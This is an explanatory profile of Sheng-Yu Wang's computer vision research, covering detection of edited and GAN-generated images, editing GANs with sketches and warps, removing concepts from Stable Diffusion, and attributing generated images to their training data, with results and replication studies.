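# Sheng-Yu Wang's research, from detecting fake images to tracing their training data

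## Studies, posts and collaborators, 2015 to 2026

Sheng-Yu Wang is a computer vision researcher who works on generative image models, which learn from many example images to produce new ones. Wang's first papers in the field, written at the University of California, Berkeley, are about detecting edited and machine-made images. Most of the later papers, from a PhD at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh, are about data attribution, which means finding the training images that most influenced a given generated image. Both topics concern what a person can learn from an image about the process that made it. A detector only has to judge whether an image is real or fake, while attribution has to identify particular images among the millions or billions in a training set.

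The dblp bibliography page *Sheng-Yu Wang* includes two papers that are probably by other people with the same name, one from 2011 on recognizing people and cars in compressed video and one from 2023 on a voltage converter. Neither appears on Wang's own CV.

### Berkeley, 2015 to 2020

Wang studied at Berkeley from August 2015 to May 2019, earning bachelor's degrees in computer science and applied mathematics with a minor in physics. Some of Wang's earliest research was in condensed matter physics with Michael Crommie, and Wang is one of eleven authors of a 2020 paper in *Nature Electronics* about writing and erasing patterns of charge carriers in stacks of atom-thin materials. Wang also worked with Fisher Yu at Berkeley DeepDrive, a center for research on automated driving, then spent a year at the university's AI lab, BAIR, with Alexei Efros, Andrew Owens, Richard Zhang and Oliver Wang.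 The year at BAIR led to two forensics papers, one on faces altered in Photoshop (2019) and one on images generated by neural networks (2020).

On a homepage from about 2020, Wang described moving from the structure of materials to the structure of perception. Wang named two main interests there, and later papers follow both. One was building generators that give people more control over shape, pose and style, so that they could express themselves more freely. The other was "capturing realism", or finding which changes to a picture seem small to people and how far those changes can go before the picture looks unreal.

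### Carnegie Mellon and Adobe, 2020 to 2026

In August 2020 Wang began a PhD at CMU's Robotics Institute under Jun-Yan Zhu. Zhu also came from the Berkeley group, having completed a doctorate there under Efros in 2017, according to the profile *Jun-Yan Zhu* on SIGGRAPH's history site. Zhu had also been a research scientist at Adobe Research, where Wang became an intern in May 2022. Wang still listed the internship as current in late 2025. On its Robotics Institute page, Zhu's lab lists research questions that include how creators could rewrite a model's rules, how they could opt in or out of a model at any time, and how to credit those who opt in. Much of Wang's doctoral work addresses one of these questions.

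Three companies supported the PhD with fellowships: Uber in 2021, Snap in December 2022 and Google in November 2024. Lindahl (2024), writing for the Robotics Institute, reported that the Google award was in the "Machine Perception" category and would last until 2026. Lindahl wrote that the research aimed to attribute synthetic content to the data behind it, let contributors remove their data from training, and build forensic tools. So forensics was still part of the plan, though by then most of the papers were about attribution.

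Wang presented the thesis proposal, *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, on November 20, 2024. The Robotics Institute announced the defense for July 15, 2026, under the title *Tracing Generated Content Back to Training Data*. Zhu chaired the same committee both times, with Deva Ramanan, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, Efros from Berkeley and David Bau from Northeastern University as the other members. The proposal covered a way to test attribution methods and a new method based on unlearning, which adjusts a model as if it had never seen a chosen item. By the defense Wang had added work on what the results mean, including which features of an image best predict its influence.

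The announcement was published before the defense, and public sources do not confirm whether the defense took place, whether CMU has awarded the degree, or where Wang works now. Wang's latest known affiliation is still CMU, as listed on *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, a July 2026 paper by Wang, Nitzan and colleagues. The paper presents a measure of how alike two images are in a specified respect, such as color or pose.

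### Collaborators

Efros and Zhang worked with Wang on both detection and attribution. They co-wrote the two Berkeley forensics papers and the 2026 similarity paper, as well as Wang's three main attribution papers from CMU: the 2023 benchmark, the 2024 unlearning method and *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025). Owens and Oliver Wang took part only in the forensics work.

Zhang, Eli Shechtman and Aaron Hertzmann work at Adobe Research. Hertzmann joined the collaboration for the unlearning paper and has worked on the attribution papers since. Shechtman worked on the 2023 paper about removing concepts from a model. All three contributed to a 2025 report on identifying which artists a user named in a prompt, given only the resulting image.

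Bau contributed to the work on editing and customizing models, co-writing a 2023 paper on searching collections of generative models, a 2024 paper on customizing a generator with one pair of images, and both of the GAN papers described below. Nupur Kumari is first author of the concept-removal paper and of a 2025 report on image editing, and co-wrote the search and image-pair papers. Wang also mentored students who went on to lead joint papers: Daohan Lu on model search, Maxwell Jones on image pairs and Grace Su on artists' names.

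### Reshaping a GAN with a few drawings

Between his work on forensics and his work on attribution, Wang wrote two papers with Bau and Zhu about altering image generators that were already trained. Both used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which have two parts. The generator, *G*, turns a list of random numbers, *z*, into an image, and the discriminator, *D*, classifies images as real or generated. Training adjusts the weights, the millions of numbers inside each network, so that *D* gets better at spotting fakes and *G* gets better at making fakes that *D* misses. After training, *G* can turn each new *z* into a new image without *D*. To adapt a finished model, researchers often fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a few new examples. This is much less work than starting over.

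Suppose someone has a generator of cats in general and wants one that makes only reclining cats. Wang, Bau and Zhu (2021), in *Sketch Your Own GAN*, let the user ask for this by supplying one or a few line drawings. Ordinary fine-tuning would fail here, because a GAN trained on drawings learns to produce drawings. Their solution was to pass each generated photo through a fixed network, *F*, that converts photos to sketches, and to have a discriminator, $D_Y$, compare the result with the user's sketches, *y*:

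$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sketch}} = \mathbb{E}_{y}\,\log D_Y(y) + \mathbb{E}_{z}\,\log\big(1 - D_Y(F(G(z)))\big)$$

Training the discriminator raises this quantity, and training the generator lowers it. Using this objective alone made the images worse and less varied because it doesn't reward realism. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second discriminator, which compares the outputs with the original model's training photos, and gave its term a weight of 0.7.

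They used a GAN called StyleGAN2 and changed only a small part of its generator, the "mapping network", which converts *z* into an intermediate code. The rest of the generator, which turns that code into an image, stayed the same. Tuning the whole generator produced severe artifacts. The new model therefore learned to limit its output to those images the original could already generate that fit the sketch.

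For the numerical tests they hand-picked 2,500 real photos to represent each target, such as standing cats, and measured the Fréchet inception distance between these photos and the model's output (lower is better). With thirty sketches and no data augmentation, the distance fell from 58.71 to 33.94 for standing cats and from 32.64 to 16.70 for gabled churches. A single sketch lowered it to 44.68 for the cats but hardly helped with horses seen from the side (42.24 to 41.50). A much simpler method, adding one constant shift to the intermediate code, reached 19.71 on churches but only 54.04 on cats, so the more complex method improved on it more for cats than for churches.

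These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. The "user" sketches came from the same photo-to-sketch network that the training relies on, and each model's score is from whichever training step did best on the evaluation photos. The only evidence for sketches by real people, taken from the Quickdraw collection, is sample images. The method worked on simple outlines such as a cat's head, but it often failed on abstract styles and complex poses, and it failed on a horse by Picasso. It also needs the original training photos and more than 30,000 training steps, and it cannot change color or texture.

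Wang, Bau and Zhu (2022), in *Rewriting Geometric Rules of a GAN*, aimed to produce shapes that the original model could not, such as cats with a rabbit's long ears. The user drags points on up to ten generated images to new positions, and standard warping software moves the pixels in between. Fine-tuning then adjusts the generator until the same *z* gives the warped image instead of the original. The training error is LPIPS, which compares two images by a neural network's internal responses to them and tracks human judgment better than comparing pixels does.

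With only ten examples, the model at first memorized them. In the StyleGAN family, the code fed to the early layers controls shape, and the code fed to the later layers controls color and texture. To prevent memorization, the method replaces the later codes with random ones. This changes a cat's coat but not its shape, so the user's warp still applies, and each edit can provide unlimited training examples. On cats, with all weights free to change, this cut the error in the edited region from 0.40 to 0.28.

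It turned out that changing a single layer worked almost as well as changing them all. Better still, the change could be "low-rank":

$$W' = W + UV$$

Here *W* is the layer's original matrix of weights, and *U* and *V* are two thin matrices, 50 columns and 50 rows respectively, whose product has the same size as *W*. Storing them takes about 0.6 megabytes, against 60 for the full model. Edits also combine by addition. If $\theta$ is the original set of weights and $\theta'_k$ the set after edit *k*, then

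$$\theta'_{\text{new}} = \theta + \sum_k \alpha_k(\theta'_k - \theta)$$

gives a model with all the edits at once, each at a strength $\alpha_k$ that the user sets with a slider. Nothing in the training guarantees this, and Wang and colleagues wrote that it surprised them.

They tried eight edits on models of cats, horses and houses, with five held-out examples for each. On cats, the error in the edited region was 0.30, compared with 0.53 for an earlier object copy-and-paste method that Bau and Zhu had helped develop. A rival system that matches points between images and applies the user's warp to each new picture had a lower error on cats (0.24) but a higher error on horses (0.41 against 0.30) and houses (0.47 against 0.37). It also has to align every new image with all the examples, a step the edited GAN doesn't need.

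The model could not learn the edit when the user warped only the cat's left ear in every example. Wang and colleagues then hid the right half of each image during training, so that the model got no information about right ears, and both ears changed. The cat model evidently had symmetry built into its weights. Attempts to put a star on each cat's forehead produced blurry stars in the right place, so the method reshapes existing parts much better than it adds new ones.

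In the same paper, Wang and colleagues ran the detector from the 2020 forensics paper on the warped cats, because an edited face model could be used to spread misinformation. Its average precision was 98.3%, which means it almost always scored fakes as more suspicious than real photos. Its accuracy was only 59.58%, because the fixed cut-off between "real" and "fake" was in the wrong place for this model. Resetting the cut-off would require a few labeled samples, which someone who encounters a picture from an unknown generator does not have.

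The most important result for the later work is that a small, targeted change to the weights altered everything the model produced afterwards. The obvious way to take something out of a model is to remove the relevant pictures from the training data and train again, but this takes a lot of time and computation, according to slides for a guest lecture on data ownership at MIT. Editing the weights avoids that work, and the 2023 research on removing concepts applies the idea to image generators that take text prompts.

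### Diffusion models and the text that steers them

Those generators are mostly diffusion models. To train one, researchers take an image $x$, mix it with random noise $\epsilon$ in an amount set by a step number $t$, and have the network predict the noise from the mixture $x_t$ and the caption $c$. The training loss is the squared error of that prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}(x, c) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\big\|^2$$

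The model generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little of the predicted noise at each step. Anyone with the model's weights can compute its training loss on any single image. Wang's unlearning method depends on comparing that loss before and after a change to the model.

A separate network turns the prompt into one vector per word or word fragment, and these vectors influence the image through cross-attention. Each cross-attention layer computes a "query" for every location in the image being generated, and a "key" and a "value" for every word. The better a word's key matches a location's query, the more the word's value contributes to that location. Words therefore affect the image through a small share of the model's weights, so those weights are a natural target for changing how the model handles a particular phrase.

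The best-known open model of this kind is Stable Diffusion, released in 2022. Its developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B, a public index of more than five billion captioned web images. Because both the model's weights and the index were public, outsiders could investigate which of those images influenced a given output.

The quickest way to look for the training images that influenced a generated picture is to search for similar ones. A neural network such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions, converts each picture into a list of several hundred numbers, and similar pictures get similar lists. These lists form a feature space, in which a computer can find a new image's nearest neighbors within moments, even among billions of pictures. But a photograph can closely resemble a generated picture without having affected it, for instance because the image generator learned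 the same thing from thousands of other images.

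## Detecting edited faces and generated images

### Faces warped in Photoshop

Wang's first forensics paper is about ordinary retouching. In 2019 the press was mostly worried about deepfakes, but Wang and the paper's co-authors thought that Photoshop was responsible for far more of the manipulated pictures in circulation. They chose one common edit, which is to warp a face so that it looks more attractive or has a different expression. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Photoshopped Faces by Scripting Photoshop*, trained neural networks to recognize this edit, show where it happened and partly reverse it. (The second Wang is Oliver Wang of Adobe.)

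Training required many edited faces, and no large collection of hand-edited ones existed, so the team wrote a script to edit faces in Photoshop. Photoshop's Face-Aware Liquify tool fits a mesh to a face and moves the mesh according to 16 settings, such as nose width, eye distance and chin height. The script chose settings at random and made six edited versions of each photo, producing 1.1 million edited faces from about 185,000 real ones. A retoucher wouldn't choose settings at random, but the researchers expected random edits to cover the realistic ones. To check this, they hired a professional artist to alter 50 photos, which took an average of 7.8 minutes each.

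A classifier estimates whether a face is warped at all. A separate network predicts a flow field, which gives two numbers for every pixel: how far the edit moved it horizontally and vertically. To get correct answers for training, the researchers ran existing motion-estimation software on each original and its edited copy. Let $X$ be the edited image, $U$ the true flow and $\mathcal{F}(X)$ the predicted flow. The two main parts of the training error are

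$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} = \|M \odot (\mathcal{F}(X) - U)\|_2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \|\mathcal{T}(X;\mathcal{F}(X)) - X_{\text{orig}}\|_1$$

The mask $M$ removes pixels where the motion estimate is unreliable, and $\mathcal{T}$ moves the pixels of $X$ back along the predicted flow. The first term measures errors in the predicted movement, and the second measures how much the restored image differs from the original. The second term alone gave poor results in areas with little texture, where many different warps produce nearly the same pixels. A third term encourages the predicted flow to vary smoothly across the face.

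Forty people on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at a real and an edited image side by side for six seconds and picked the edited one. After 15 practice pairs, they were right 53.5% of the time on the script's edits, hardly better than guessing. The best classifier, working on high-resolution images, was right every time. People noticed the artist's edits more easily, scoring 71.1% to the classifier's 98.0%. Judging one photo at a time, the classifier was 97.1% accurate on the script's edits and 90.0% on the artist's. The comparison somewhat favored the classifier, because it had trained on about a million edits and the people had practiced on only 15 pairs.

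Reversing the edit worked less well. On the artist's photos, it brought the image closer to the original by 2.21 decibels on average, equivalent to removing about 40% of the squared pixel error. When the artist used Photoshop's general Liquify brush, which can push any part of a picture around, the attempted repair made the images slightly worse (by 0.72 decibels), and the classifier's accuracy was 64.0%.

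Accuracy also depended on what happened to a picture after the edit. When the researchers uploaded the artist's fakes to Facebook, which compresses images, the high-resolution classifier's accuracy dropped to 55.0%. A low-resolution version scored 67.0% if its training had included compressed and resized images, and 57.0% if it had not. In a test on 60 photos, described in the 2019 paper's supplemental material, printing and scanning reduced accuracy from 94.2% to 69.2%.

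In the supplement, the researchers also tested what the classifier was responding to by warping images of pure random noise with the same tool. The classifier still tended to give these higher scores than unwarped noise, so it must have learned some fine-grained traces of warping that have nothing to do with faces. But a classifier trained only on warped noise scored 49.6% on real faces, so those traces weren't enough. On the project page for the tool, Wang and colleagues told users that the problem was "by no means" solved and that edits made with other software might escape detection.

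### One detector for many generators

By 2020, a classifier trained on real photos and one generator's output could detect that generator's images fairly easily. Such classifiers usually did badly on other generators, and new ones kept appearing. In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether a detector trained on a single generator could recognize the output of others. A CNN, or convolutional neural network, processes images through layers of small filters. Most image generators of the time were CNNs that built a picture by repeatedly enlarging and filtering a small grid of numbers, so they might all leave similar traces.

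The detector was ResNet-50, a standard image classifier already trained to recognize everyday objects. The researchers trained it further on images from ProGAN, an early high-quality GAN. They used 20 copies of ProGAN, each trained on a different category, such as cats, airplanes or sofas. For each category they collected 18,000 generated images and 18,000 real ones, for a total of 720,000 images.

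They then assembled a test collection called ForenSynths, with images from 11 generators. Six are GANs, including ProGAN, the only one of the 11 that the detector had trained on. Two others turn a labeled layout into a street scene. The rest are a program that brightens dark photos, a super-resolution program that adds detail to small images, and a face-swapping program called DeepFake in the paper. Some of the test sets are small, with 360 images for the dark photos and 440 for super-resolution.

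The main measure is average precision. The detector gives every image a score for how fake it looks, and the researchers rank the images by score. Among the $n$ highest-ranked images, precision $P_n$ is the share that really are fake, and recall $R_n$ is the share of all the fakes that appear there. Then

$$\text{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

Suppose the ranking of four images is fake, real, fake, real. Precision is 1 at the first fake and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is about 83%. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and random scores give about 50% when half the images are fake. Average precision depends only on the order of the images, so it doesn't require a cut-off score for calling an image fake.

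The most important design choice was to damage the training images. In one version, each image had a 50% chance of being blurred and, separately, a 50% chance of JPEG compression. In another, both chances were 10%. The test images were left alone. These are the average precision scores, in percent, for some of the generators:

| Test images | No blur or JPEG | 50% chance of each | 10% chance of each |
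|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 96.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 |
| BigGAN | 72.2 | 88.2 | 84.5 |
| CycleGAN | 84.0 | 96.8 | 93.5 |
| GauGAN | 67.0 | 98.1 | 89.5 |
| Super-resolution | 93.6 | 63.9 | 70.5 |
| DeepFake | 98.2 | 66.3 | 89.0 |
| Mean of all 11 | 90.1 | 90.8 | 92.6 |

Blurring and compression probably produced these gains by destroying the finest detail in the training images. A classifier trained on such images can't rely on fine detail specific to ProGAN and has to use traces that survive the damage, which other generators may share. The losses on super-resolution fit this explanation, because those images differ from real photos only in their fine detail. Wang and colleagues had no clear explanation for the drop on DeepFake images, which also go through blending and video compression after the network produces the face. The overall mean hardly changed at the 50% setting, because large gains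 on some generators offset large losses on others.

Variety in the training data also mattered more than quantity. A detector trained on only two of the 20 categories had a mean score of 81.3%. The 2020 paper's supplement reports 87.8% for a detector trained on the same number of images from all 20. The GAN's developers released StyleGAN2 while the researchers were finishing the paper, and the unchanged detector scored 99.1% on its images.

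Accuracy was much lower than these scores suggest. With the cut-off from training and the 10% setting, the detector correctly classified 70.2% of BigGAN images, 53.5% of DeepFake images and 50.5% of super-resolution images. Wang, Bau and Zhu later had the same problem with their warped cats. Resetting the cut-off with one real and one fake example raised the BigGAN figure to 74.0%, and the best possible cut-off gave only 81.1%. On 2,000 faces from a website that mixes real and StyleGAN portraits, accuracy was 83.6%, but fell to 74.9% when the researchers shrank the images first.

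Wang and colleagues qualified the result. They pointed out that in GAN training the generator never beats its discriminator, and that if this changed, generated images might suddenly become indistinguishable from real ones. A forger also needs only one convincing picture and can keep generating images until one gets past the detector. Most of the damaging fakes known at the time were made with ordinary editing software, and the new detector did no better than chance when they ran it on the Photoshopped faces from 2019.

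### How well the detector has lasted

Two independent studies repeated the work in 2021. Frank and Holz (2021), in *[RE] CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, rewrote the method from scratch and confirmed that image damage and variety help. Their mean score at the 50% setting was 93.8%, three points above the original, but they had misread the procedure and were always applying blur and compression together, to half of the images. After they corrected this, the mean was 91.4%.

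Frank and Holz also found that some of the published numbers are unstable. In three runs with identical settings, the score on the dark photos ranged from 84.8% to 90.7%, and the scores on super-resolution and DeepFake images also varied by several points. Small differences on those three test sets therefore mean little. When Frank and Holz asked why the damage helps, Wang and the co-authors agreed that the exact reason was hard to identify.

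Frank and Holz's most worrying result was that detectors trained on images of cats and horses from the newer StyleGAN2 did clearly worse on other generators than detectors trained on the same two categories from ProGAN. They suggested that ProGAN might have more in common with the other generators in the test, most of which were about the same age as ProGAN. If so, people who rely on detectors may have to keep adding images from new generators to the training data.

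In a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *A Generalized Analytic for the Detection of Synthetic Media*, Reilly (2021) reproduced the published scores exactly with the released models. Reilly then mixed images from 13 sources into one test, so that no single cut-off could suit them all, and the best retrained model still had an average precision of 95.0%. On two newer collections of face swaps, however, Celeb-DF and Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, every version of the detector scored between 51% and 54%, and Reilly concluded that it was unsuitable for detecting deepfakes. Training on about 172,000 images from a wider StyleGAN2 set did not improve the face-swap results, and it gave a lower mean score on the original test collection than training on ProGAN images did.

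*AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) includes results for eight GANs that were not in ForenSynths. On these, the 2020 detector has a mean average precision of 92% but a mean accuracy of 74%, ranging from 60.8% to 91.9%. It therefore still ranks images from unfamiliar GANs fairly well, but its threshold for calling an image fake is often wrong. FatFormer, a later detector, was at least 98.3% accurate on each GAN.

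Diffusion models are a bigger change, and researchers now treat them as a separate problem. *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes* (2025) groups the 2020 detector with four successors trained on the same ProGAN images and calls them all "GAN-generalized". Among the successors, NPR looks for patterns that enlargement leaves among neighboring pixels, while UniFD classifies images by their position in CLIP's feature space. The paper also compares two detectors whose training images were made for detecting diffusion images. DRCT learns from pictures that a diffusion model has reconstructed, and B-Free learns from pictures in which a model has filled in a missing part, so that it can't identify fakes by their subject matter. The 2020 training set has stayed in use longer than the classifier, but the decision to build new training sets suggests that GAN images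 alone prepare a detector poorly for diffusion images.

Another detector, DIRE (2023), passes a picture through a diffusion model and measures how closely the model can reconstruct it, according to *Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics* (2026). (DIRE's first author is Zhendong Wang, not Sheng-Yu Wang.) The 2026 paper also notes that none of these detectors can trace an image to its source.

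### Which artist did the prompt name?

Wang returned to classification with *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (Su, Shechtman and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well software could work out the artist named in a prompt from the generated image alone. Users of image generators often ask for a picture "in the style of" a named artist. In a sample of 10,000 prompts from users of the Midjourney generator, about a quarter named at least one artist. Some art-sharing sites forbid uploading pictures made this way, but they receive only the picture, not the prompt.

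The team built a dataset of 1.95 million images covering 110 artists. Most came from three open diffusion models, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PixArt-Σ, and a few thousand from Midjourney. The team used both simple prompts, for "a picture of" something in the artist's style, and complex prompts, which were real users' requests and often full of other style instructions. The researchers inserted different artists' names into the same prompts so that a classifier couldn't identify an artist from the subject of the picture. They kept ten artists and a set of prompts out of training, and also made images from prompts containing two or three artists' names.

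One of the better methods was a prototypical network. It starts from CLIP and averages the features of an artist's real works to get one point, the prototype. Training then moves generated images toward the prototype of the artist named in the prompt. To add a new artist, a user only has to average some of that artist's works. Su and colleagues trained it with the 10% blur-and-JPEG setting from the 2020 detector. Its main rival, CSD, had learned to compare styles from about 500,000 real artworks, and it looked for the most similar image in a labeled collection of generated ones. Their accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

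| Images | Chance | CSD | Prototypical network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, 100 known artists, simple prompts | 1 | 66.4 | 74.9 |
| SDXL, 100 known artists, complex prompts | 1 | 30.1 | 40.3 |
| SDXL, 10 new artists, simple prompts | 10 | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| SDXL, 10 new artists, complex prompts | 10 | 44.4 | 57.7 |
| PixArt-Σ, 100 known artists, simple prompts | 1 | 38.0 | 40.8 |
| PixArt-Σ, 100 known artists, complex prompts | 1 | 9.4 | 12.6 |
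| PixArt-Σ, 10 new artists, simple prompts | 10 | 35.3 | 23.8 |
| PixArt-Σ, 10 new artists, complex prompts | 10 | 8.8 | 14.9 |

Complex prompts are harder because the artist's name has less effect on the picture. CSD does better on new artists when the prompt is simple and the style is obvious. The prototypical network does better on complex prompts, probably because it was trained on generated images, in which an artist's style often looks different than in their real work. Extra names also make the task harder, since each one changes the picture less than the one before.

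Unfamiliar generators were also a problem again. Training on images from more generators did not improve accuracy on a generator left out of the training set. In the same paper, Su, Wang and their co-authors call generalization to future generators "a continuous challenge" for detecting fakes in general.

A website might only need to know whether a prompt named any artist at all. The best accuracy on that yes-or-no question was 92.5% for simple prompts but only 70.7% for complex ones, compared with 50% for guessing. At 70.7% accuracy, a site that removed pictures automatically would make many mistakes.

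Su and colleagues did not test images from models that users had fine-tuned on an artist's work, which is another common way to copy a style. They tried two newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, and found that artists' names often had little or no effect on the pictures, perhaps because the developers had filtered the training data. Users of those models may still be able to get the style by describing it, in which case the prompt contains no name to identify.

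## Two papers of 2023: removing concepts and testing attribution

Artists complain mainly that developers train image generators on their work without asking and without paying. Zhu, in *Ensuring Data Ownership in Generative Visual Models*, the slides for the MIT lecture, pointed out that creative platforms commonly let people withdraw their work and get paid for it. Withdrawal and payment are harder to offer with a generative model, because customers see only generated pictures and everything the model has learned is mixed together in its weights. Wang and colleagues presented a paper on each problem at the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) in October 2023. Kumari led the one on removal, and Wang led the one on working out which training images deserve credit.

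### Overwriting Grumpy Cat

Grumpy Cat was a real cat with a famously sour face, and Stable Diffusion can draw it from the name alone. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) wanted to stop the model from doing this without harming its ability to draw other cats. They first tried raising the training loss on pictures of Grumpy Cat, so that the model would get worse at drawing it. This also made the model worse at drawing similar cats, and with longer training it began to produce noise.

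That approach doesn't specify what the model should draw instead. In concept ablation, the user chooses a replacement. Grumpy Cat is the "target" concept, and "cat", the broader concept that overwrites it, is the "anchor". ChatGPT wrote 200 prompts containing the word "cat", and Stable Diffusion made 1,000 images from them. The researchers then copied each prompt and changed "cat" to "Grumpy Cat". Each training example has an image of an ordinary cat ($x$), an anchor prompt ($c$) and a target prompt ($c^*$).

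At each training step, the program adds noise to the image to get $x_t$ and has the model predict that noise twice, once with each prompt. Training makes the prediction for "Grumpy Cat" match the prediction for "cat". Leaving out a weight that depends on the step number, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,\text{sg}\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\big] - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c^*)\big\|^2$$

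The symbol "sg", for stop-gradient, means that training treats the first prediction as fixed. Only the second changes, so Grumpy Cat becomes more like an ordinary cat rather than the reverse. Ideally the first prediction would come from an untouched copy of the original model, but two large networks take up a lot of memory. The researchers instead used the model being trained for both predictions, assuming that its predictions for cats would stay about the same.

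The formal goal is to minimize the difference between the probability distributions of images the model makes for the two prompts, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Matching the noise predictions serves this goal because each step of a diffusion model draws from a normal distribution with a fixed spread, and the predicted noise determines its center. For two normal distributions with the same spread, the divergence is proportional to the squared distance between their centers, which gives the loss above.

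Kumari and colleagues also tried a "noise-based" variant, which pairs the Grumpy Cat prompt with a picture of some other cat and then trains in the ordinary way:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c^*)\big\|^2$$

Here the model has to match the noise the program actually added, instead of its own prediction for "cat". This variant learned more slowly and did worse on two of the four characters tested, so the researchers used the first version, which they call "model-based", from then on.

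The name "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", so changing the model's response to the name could also change its response to the word. To prevent this, the full objective adds $\lambda\,\mathcal{L}(x, c)$, the ordinary training loss on the cat images with their original captions, weighted by $\lambda$, which was 1 for Grumpy Cat.

The researchers compared updating the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers, the text embedding (the prompt's word vectors) and the whole image network. Changing only the embedding worked about as well on correctly spelled prompts but was less reliable when the name was slightly misspelled. Changing the cross-attention matrices still worked with such misspellings but affected related concepts slightly more.

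### Characters, painters and copied images

The paper describes 16 removal tasks. Four target characters (Grumpy Cat, Snoopy, Nemo and R2D2), and four target artists' styles (Van Gogh, Dalí, Monet and the living illustrator Greg Rutkowski). The other eight target training images that Stable Diffusion had memorized and could reproduce almost exactly. Removing one concept took about five minutes.

To check for side effects, the team generated images of four related concepts for each character or style. For Grumpy Cat, these were British Shorthair, Himalayan, Scottish Fold and Persian cats. The edited models mostly retained the related concepts, and did so better than models edited by simply raising the loss. There was some damage, though. For example, some Monets looked worse after the removal of Van Gogh. The edits had little effect on less closely related images. On captions of everyday scenes,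 the edited models had an average Fréchet inception distance of 16.99, compared with 16.35 for the original.

The method can also remove a combination of concepts while keeping the individual concepts. To remove "kids with guns", the researchers used "kids" as the anchor and added ordinary training on pictures of kids and of guns. They measured how closely the images generated for "kids with guns" matched each word in CLIP's feature space. The match with "guns" fell from 0.60 to 0.52, while the match with "kids" barely changed (0.63 to 0.62).

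Memorized images were harder to set up for removal, because a reworded caption often still produced the copy. The team had ChatGPT write paraphrases, used the ten that least often led to copies as anchors, and treated the three worst as additional targets. They also filtered any remaining copies out of the generated training images. Updating the whole image network worked best for memorized images. With the original captions, the average share of outputs that closely resembled the memorized image fell from 60.1% to 0.3%. The weakest result was for a café picture in the style of Van Gogh, where the share fell from 56.5% to 1.5%. The training had targeted these same captions, so the figures don't show how well the removal works for every other prompt.

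Wang and the other authors gave a political reason for the work as well as a technical one, writing that every creator should have the right to opt out of large models at any time, for any image they have created. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Addressing Copyright, Compensation Issues in Generative AI* (2023), Kumari said the method could be an option for artists who want to opt out.

Concept ablation covers only part of that right. It needs a prompt that makes the model generate the thing to be removed. Such a prompt exists for a famous character or a painter whose name people type, but usually not for an ordinary photograph among billions, even if the photograph affected the model. Scale is another problem. The researchers removed four characters from one model and four styles from another about as successfully as when they removed each separately, but a public opt-out system might receive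 many thousands of requests. Zhu's slides list the number of concepts that can be removed as an open question.

The paper also warns that whoever controls the model could misuse the method to remove concepts that other people want to keep, or to replace a concept with a misleading one. For example, a user who asks for Grumpy Cat could get a picture of Garfield.

### Removed, or only hidden?

The main doubt is whether the model has lost the concept or has only stopped generating it. The university's 2023 article called this unclear, and Zhu's slides still listed it as a limitation a year later. One reason for the doubt is that the loss function trains the model to respond to one set of prompts as it responds to another, but does not penalize it for retaining information about Grumpy Cat. Kumari and colleagues therefore did not guarantee that the edited model could never produce the target.

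In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani, Bau and colleagues (2025) distinguished methods that steer a model away from a concept from methods that destroy its ability to make the concept. They did not test concept ablation, but its design puts it closer to steering. They found that more thorough methods tended to do more harm to unrelated concepts. Other research on similar methods, including *Unstable Unlearning* by Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) and *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* by Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), found that removal often does not last and that a concept's absence from a model's pictures does not prove the model has lost it.

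Newer methods also outperform concept ablation at its original task. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for concept removal, compares it with four others, three of which were far better at removing the target and preserving everything else. Concept ablation did worst on objects. Even the better methods damaged closely related concepts, and a model that had lost "bicycle" struggled with "motorbike". *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) also reports damage to related concepts. Removing an artist who opts out could therefore make the model worse at imitating other artists who never asked to be removed, or who would prefer to stay in and be paid.

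### Creating a known influence

Paying contributors requires knowing whose images influenced a model's output, and in 2023 there was no way to check a method that claimed to find them. Retraining a model like Stable Diffusion without certain images, to see whether its output changed, took too much computation. In *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023) instead trained a finished model further on a picture they had chosen, then generated new images with it. They therefore knew one image that had influenced the results.

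They added pictures by customization, briefly fine-tuning a generator on one or a few pictures so that it can depict the object or style they show. They used Custom Diffusion, which Kumari, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2022), a paper that Wang did not co-write. A user supplies a few photos of a pet dog, for example, and the program trains the model on them with captions such as "photo of a V* dog", where "V*" is a new word whose meaning the model learns during training. Kumari and colleagues noticed that when they fine-tuned all the weights, the cross-attention layers changed the most, although they hold only 5% of the weights. Custom Diffusion therefore updates only the key and value matrices in those layers, along with the new word. Training takes about six minutes, and each customized model needs 75 megabytes of storage, compared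 with three gigabytes for a rival method that updates all the weights. Concept ablation reused this code and, in most tests, changed the same matrices to remove a concept.

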